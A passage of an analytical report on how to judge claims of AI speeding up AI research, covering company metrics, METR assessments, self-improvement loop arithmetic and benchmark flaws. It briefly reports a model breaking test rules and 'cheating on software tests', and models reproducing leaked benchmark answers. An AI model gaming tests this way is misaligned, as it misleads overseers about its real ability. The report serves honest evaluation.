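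By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Written records probably capture coding better than they capture conversations in which researchers drop a bad idea. The models may also rate work by other copies of Claude too generously, although a steady bias would affect the level of the index more than its growth.

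The 26% is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If that work took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be higher, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, because people have to supervise the tasks it does lead.

OpenAI reported in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says its research staff now use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents,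 not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's figures on task outcomes are more useful. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. The company used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Messy research probably produces more uncertain outcomes than routine coding, so the remaining tasks may be easier than average.

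In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the improvement loop is weak, citing OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as flat. But the success rate could stay flat even as agents improved if researchers were giving them harder work. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person corrects for some of this, but two four-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. OpenAI could settle the question by giving old and new models the same set of past research tasks.

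High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. The company's researchers are running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI says its computing power has also grown a lot. It expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

### Completing research alone

Anthropic's best evidence that its models can do research independently comes from an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation.

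The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, so they did more than write code. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

In a later experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct bad behaviour in a model much closer to a finished product, an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and brought the model's scores close to those of Anthropic's released models. This removes some of the doubt about transfer, but Anthropic again supplied the problem and a way to measure success.

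Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

The company has tried to measure one part of that judgement, choosing what to do next. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025.

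In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The model may still be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher has to know when to follow its suggestions.

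According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without human help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can set its own questions and needs less supervision. Announcing a research "intern" is therefore not a claim to have automated research.

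### Making overall progress faster

Anthropic's figures for AI's effect on its work are smaller the more directly they measure research progress. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was lower, partly because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

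METR's November assessment is the strongest outside evidence that AI is speeding up overall progress. METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores. If the earlier pace is 1, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. The pace without that extra help would have been 1.18, so the help sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR's range for the acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8, which gives a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 if AI's share stays at 80%.

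This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's statement in August, though the baselines differ. METR compared the recent pace with an earlier one that already included some help from AI, while Anthropic compared its research with research done without AI.

METR spent about 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models. Computation is the usual explanation for better scores, but METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It warned, AP reports, that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

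Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The company plans to publish its own analysis, which could add useful detail but wouldn't be an independent check.

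At 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress would take a little over five years. The fast scenario requires much faster progress than that, so it depends on the pace continuing to rise. METR thinks it could, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of data will soon slow AI research. It counts less against the view that progress in other fields will be delayed, because METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, where feedback is fast and easy to get.

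People often mistake a faster pace for self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue without more staff, computation or other outside inputs. One measured increase in pace can't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, particularly if the company was adding such inputs at the same time.

### Questions for a new claim

1. **What did the company count?** Lines of code, tokens and agent-hours show how much people use AI, not how much progress it produces.
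2. **Who chose the problem and the score?** If people supplied both, the AI has not shown that it can choose a worthwhile question or recognise a good answer.
3. **Who judged the result?** Ratings by the company's own model need a check by people outside the company, at least on a sample.
4. **How often did people step in, and which attempts are missing?** A high success rate is less impressive if the count includes attempts that people rescued or leaves out the unclear ones.
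5. **How much of the whole research process does the task take up?** If the answer is 5%, even an infinite speed-up makes the whole process only about 5% faster.
6. **What is the comparison?** Work without any AI, work with last year's AI and the company's pace two years ago are three different baselines.
7. **What else grew?** More computation, more staff or better data could account for some of the gain.
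8. **Did the improvement reach a released model?** A method that works only on small models may contribute nothing to the next generation.

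## Calculating whether the improvement loop sustains itself

The fast scenario needs AI progress to keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and chips stop growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the improvement loop must be for that to happen. By their rough calculation, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

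### How the loop works

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If better methods cut that computation to a third, efficiency triples. In farming, chipmaking and other established industries, each percentage gain takes more research than the last, so a research staff of fixed size progresses more and more slowly.

AI changes this because the results of research can now do research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation, the more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without outside help if:

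return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency that a company gets from each 1% growth in research effort. The other two terms measure how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises.

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose research effort must triple for efficiency to triple again in the same amount of time. If tripling efficiency makes AI good enough to triple research effort, the pace holds steady. The next tripling takes longer if effort only doubles, and less time if it quadruples.

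The table assumes that outside inputs stop growing, the first tripling takes a year, the return to research is 1, and doubling research effort doubles the pace of improvement.

| Product of the three terms | Second tripling | Fifth tripling | Ten triplings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 3 years | 81 years | About 30,000 years |
| 0.6 | 1.6 years | 5.8 years | 145 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
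| 1.2 | 9.6 months | 5 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 6 weeks | 2.4 years |

Efficiency has recently tripled about once a year, so ten triplings represent a decade of algorithmic progress. Starting from this pace, ten triplings would take more than two years even with a product of 1.5. A forecast of ten years' progress in one year therefore requires a product well above 1 or a much faster starting pace.

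The growth in the bottom rows is also too fast, because it leaves out the time each pass through the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't accelerate toward infinity unless this time rapidly approaches zero. A tripling in six weeks would be hard to achieve if the company needed three months to train and test each new model.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and the product is 0.5, each round of improvement adds half as much as the round before. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2, so the pace eventually doubles and then levels off. METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, quotes some sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending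 on computation seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

### Where 15% and 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take the efficiency figure from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pretraining and base the research effort figure on the growth in staff at leading AI companies and in the total number of AI chips.

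They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. In their comparison of models, tripling the training computation goes with a rise of about 7 points (6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of computation, and 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1). They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

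With those two terms at 1 and 6.5, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

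The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Tripling efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9 times, so each tripling would take longer than the last.

### How much the numbers can support

In a research note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how AI's capability affects research, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

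Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain used to calculate the 9% is very likely too high. METR (2026) had already criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The fourfold figure also comes from people using Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models.

The estimated return to research could be too high or too low. Other estimates of growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when they include everything a developer does after pretraining. At tenfold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the product would be 1.18, above the threshold. Tenfold seems too optimistic, because combined with 4.5-fold growth in training computation it should add about 25 ECI points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Threefold growth implies about 17 points a year, which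 is closer to Claude's progress.

Other researchers disagree about this term too. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for Forethought, found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which would put the return above 1. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a different economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An acceleration is still possible under their conclusion, because a strong enough response to AI's capability can make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

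The figure of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest gains appear only in large training runs. In an extreme version of their finding, a company with a fixed amount of computation would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms, because they would need more computation than it had.

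Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for that pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to keep building bigger ones. An AI that had to work with fixed computation might look for, and find, methods that suit small runs. Nobody has tested this for long enough to know.

### Why the loop may be getting stronger

The estimate of 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent value may be much higher. If the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the later points were worth about 12% each. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

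One reason, their model suggests, is that a more capable AI researcher adds more to a company's total effort if AI already does a large part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older studies that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the previous model. The effect on research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before the loop could sustain itself, and at 15% the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

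No company publishes this share. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share probably started very low. Growth that fast can't continue for long, but it could have changed the loop a lot since researchers collected most of the data behind the calibration.

More recent reports from Anthropic's staff suggest the same thing. According to The Indian Express, they said in October that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's most capable internal model as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If their productivity really doubled, the loop passed the threshold over that period unless the newer model scores at least 4.5 ECI points more than Mythos 5. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports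 that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

### Naam's lower estimate

Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a product between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Naam cites their model for his chart of the loop's strength, so most of the difference probably comes from different inputs.

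Two reasonable changes are enough to produce a result like his. METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold. Research also requires computation. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, so making researchers four times as productive may raise total research effort by only about 1.6 times. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't correct their 9% for it.

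| Assumptions | Product | How much stronger the loop must get |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Twofold gain for researchers | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Fourfold gain, with labour a third of research effort | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Twofold gain, with labour a third of research effort | 0.09 | 11 times |

The two estimates therefore differ more over how much AI currently helps than over how the loop works. Correcting for the cost of computation makes sense, so Naam's range is probably closer to the average strength of the loop since early 2025. It is less reliable for 2027 if researchers are handing AI a growing share of the work.

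Naam also doubts that developers can strengthen the loop by running more agents. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that additional agents get through many problems faster but bring rapidly diminishing gains on the hardest ones. METR researchers found something similar when they had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

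According to Noahpinion, Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, a persistent system can work through many neglected ideas. But a proof checker can grade a mathematical idea almost immediately, while an AI researcher may need an expensive training run to test a new method.

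### Narrow acceleration and missing data

The loop needs AI to improve only at the skills that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate without broad capability, probably along with skill at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming.

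Suppose the product is 1.2, so each tripling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% less time than the one before. The first tripling takes a year and raises broad capability by 10 points. Each later tripling adds 40% less capability than the one before, because developers lack data from medicine, management and other fields. Broad capability then rises by 10 points a year during the first tripling, 7.5 during the second and 5.6 during the third. AI would therefore improve more slowly at hospital work even as AI research accelerated.

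In this example, broad capability accelerates only if the gain from each tripling shrinks by less than 20%. A shortage of data can therefore limit the wider effects of AI without weakening the loop. It can also weaken the loop itself if AI researchers need more examples of good experimental judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues include data as an input to capability, but they have almost no figures on how much developers spend on it and don't estimate its effect. They expect better filtering of pretraining text to give a one-time boost, and think post-training data could grow more easily, especially if AI helps build RL environments. Researchers disagree about whether past algorithmic progress reduced the need for data, so the historical trend doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself without more data.

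The narrow loop might solve the problem if it discovered a far more sample-efficient way to learn. For example, a system that optimised benchmarks could happen to find a method for learning during deployment, and broad capability might then catch up quickly. Davidson's case for a fast takeoff depends on such a discovery. The model allows for this discovery but can't show how soon it would happen.

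METR's researchers had little confidence in their conclusion that Anthropic faces no major bottleneck in data, algorithms or computation in the next year. Infobae reports that their understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. METR also considered whether a new supply of data could explain Anthropic's faster progress. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new data might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted so long.

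### Temporary growth spurts

An acceleration can also stop because AI has finished the part of the job it is good at. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of the original and efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. If AI makes that process free, the total falls to 50%, so efficiency only doubles.

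The loop weakens long before that point. At first, a 1% improvement in the process that AI works on cuts the total cost by about 0.5%. Once the process is ten times cheaper, it makes up only 9% of the remaining cost, so another 1% improvement cuts the total by about 0.09%. A loop that started with a product of 1.2 would by then have a product of about 0.2.

Some parts of AI development can also improve only so far. If a piece of code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new kinds of networks, which researchers have to test in experiments that take far more resources.

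Data collection could lag behind coding. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, which AI may not be able to do for some time. If new data of this kind becomes essential, faster coding will help less and less.

A spurt may last longer if AI starts helping with the neglected process before the first gains run out. This happened when AlphaEvolve began designing algorithms, a job that had seemed relatively safe from automation.

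### Computation for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and if a million AI researchers shared the same number of chips, each would have very little computation for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments and other development work.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose labour and computation are equally important initially, and AI increases research labour 100-fold while computation stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1 it rises 10-fold, and with 0.5 it only doubles, no matter how many more researchers the company adds.

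In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace computation. They looked at how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Labour seems able to replace computation fairly easily if small experiments remain useful as models grow, but hardly at all if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

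Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The data cover only four companies and a few years of prices, and automated researchers may use computation differently from people. A company could learn more by giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra computation, then comparing their progress. Until someone does this, forecasters should state how many experiments they assume automated researchers can run.

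### Revenue that buys chips and data

The analysis so far holds computation and data fixed, but a company with better AI earns more money and can buy more of both. Customers also produce data by using the product. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people underestimate this part of the loop, since deployment both pays for training and reveals where a model fails.

These economic loops add to the algorithmic loop. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while threefold growth in efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in training computation would add about 17 ECI points a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 6.5%. Spending that money on training computation would add 0.065 × 6.5, or 0.42, to the loop's strength. Adding the 0.56 from algorithms gives 0.98, almost enough for the loop to sustain itself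 before counting any extra data.

That calculation overstates how well the loop sustains itself, because some of the revenue growth came from more people learning to use AI, and investors rather than customers have paid for much of the computation. Threefold growth also can't last once AI companies account for a large part of the economy. There is no estimate for the data part of the loop, because nobody has measured how much capability rises when a company spends more on data.

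Extra revenue also can't speed up the collection of data that depends on slow real-world results. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they are slower. Leaving them out is reasonable in a one-year forecast but would be a mistake in a ten-year one.

### How other takeoff models treat data

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how easily a takeoff calculation can leave out data. It divides the strength of the improvement loop by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result, which Burtsev calls the reproduction number, is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next. He reduces the loop's strength when some AI research fails testing or never reaches the next model.

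In Burtsev's model, acceleration is temporary because research gets harder as it nears the limits of the current approach. In his illustrative scenario, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at that limit, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. The difficulty term is 2/(1 − capability), which gives 4 at AGI and 10 at ASI. If the loop's strength stayed at 5, the reproduction number would fall from 1.25 at AGI to 0.5 at ASI, and the acceleration would end between the two. Burtsev doesn't present these values as a forecast, and a new approach could move the limit.

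He also shows that looking at one company can be misleading. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't count such exchanges separately.

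Burtsev's basic equations have no term for data, but a data shortage could be represented in his model by making progress harder or by reducing the share of research that reaches the next generation. Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 economic model, likewise makes the range of tasks AI can perform depend on effective compute. In 2026, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues built a more general model of connected research loops. Cunningham and colleagues use its mathematics to include data as something that economic growth can produce.

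| Model | How it treats data | What this means for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, main calibration | Leaves it out of the numbers | A shortage appears only if the user weakens one of the three terms |
| Cunningham and colleagues, economic version, using the framework of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | An input that grows with output | More revenue brings more data, with no allowance for how long results take |
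| AI Futures Project | Assumes it keeps pace with algorithms | Faster algorithmic progress brings faster progress in data |
| Burtsev | No separate term | A shortage has to enter as harder research or a weaker loop |
| GATE | No separate term | Enough effective compute automates a task even if nobody has recorded it |

An early date from one of these models is therefore not evidence that developers will have enough data, because the model either assumes they will or doesn't account for data limits. A forecaster can roughly correct for this by reducing the gain in broad capability from each algorithmic improvement and adding a delay for fields where results arrive slowly. If a modest reduction moves the date by several years, the forecast depends mainly on an assumption about data that nobody has measured.

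## Checking what a benchmark gain measures

Much of the evidence for fast AI progress comes from benchmarks, including METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. A score can rise because the model is better, but also because of leaked answers, a better harness or an easier standard of success. Forecasters should check for these other causes before extending the trend.

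### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model gets a problem's description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. Over six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tests explained the slow gain.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting audit. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required details missing from the problem description. In one case, a correct fix failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation".

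About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the record. The slowdown was therefore poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning used information about a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

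OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, had found 200 broken tasks and that software engineers had found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

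The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks in the benchmark to be sound. The model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought about 69 tasks had tests lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests or bad descriptions, perhaps by guessing or remembering the missing details.

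However, the broken tasks were there from the start, so they can't explain why the score more than tripled. OpenAI also found fewer and milder leaks than in SWE-bench Verified. Much of the rise is probably real, but 80.3% is not a reliable measure of how much of this work a model can do. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the code is good enough to use.

Private tests can also contain errors. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, also from Epoch AI, originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Keeping problems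 private protects them from leaks but lets fewer people spot mistakes.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, so Epoch AI withholds the rest to check whether that access raises the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems in the three easier tiers and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only the first favored the shared problems, so there is no sign that access helped.

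The same model solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Finding it was useful research, but the author had meant to test a different skill.

### Separating the model from the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

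ARC Prize tested Astra with two different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the written notes it saved. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
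|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected the score more than any change in reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

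Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement.

Astra's adapter score is closer to what a customer can get from the model with OpenAI's own tools, while its Standard score is better for comparing models or measuring a trend. Smaller changes to a test can also distort a trend. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens for each FrontierMath problem because they kept running out, but it reran only a selection of recent models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

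### The success rate behind a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate on METR's original tasks, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Headlines usually give the 50% figure.

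A simple model shows how large this gap is. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t minutes is then:

P(t) = e^(−λt)

λ is the failure rate per minute. A 50% success rate at 289 minutes gives a λ of about 0.0024, or a failure chance of 0.24% a minute. The success rate should then reach 80% at 289 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 93 minutes. The measured value of 27 minutes is less than a third of that, so Opus 4.5 becomes unreliable much sooner than a constant failure rate would predict.

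One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The model fails some short tasks because they need something it can't do, yet it completes some long ones whose steps are familiar. This would also explain why its success rate falls slowly after the early drop. If the failure rate per minute were constant, a success rate of 80% on 27-minute tasks would fall to 50% on tasks of only 84 minutes.

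METR's figures for two earlier models, which forum user tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, show a smaller gap.

| Model | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. These estimates are noisy and cover only three models, so they don't establish a trend. But a forecaster could use the same tests to argue that progress was very fast or that it had nearly stopped.

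Which figure to use depends on how easily someone can catch a failure. If a project needs ten 27-minute tasks in a row and nobody checks them, a model that succeeds at each task 80% of the time finishes the whole project only 11% of the time. If a reliable verifier catches failures and the model can retry each failed task once, that rises to 66%, assuming the attempts are independent. The 50% horizon is therefore most informative about work that is easy to check, and much less informative about an AI researcher working alone for weeks.

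### When the test is too short

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described this larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

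The estimates had already become very uncertain. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the calculation cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

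METR says it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Only five of the 228 take a person that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. One extra success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had broken the rules. METR (2026) did not consider any of these values a reliable measure of the model's ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons double every four months. At that pace, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for this one model equals about a year and a half of progress.

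### The evaluation problem

Harder tests would help for a while, but Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper obstacle they call the evaluation problem. A process that keeps improving AI needs a trustworthy signal of general ability that arrives often and can distinguish small improvements, and nobody has such a signal above human level.

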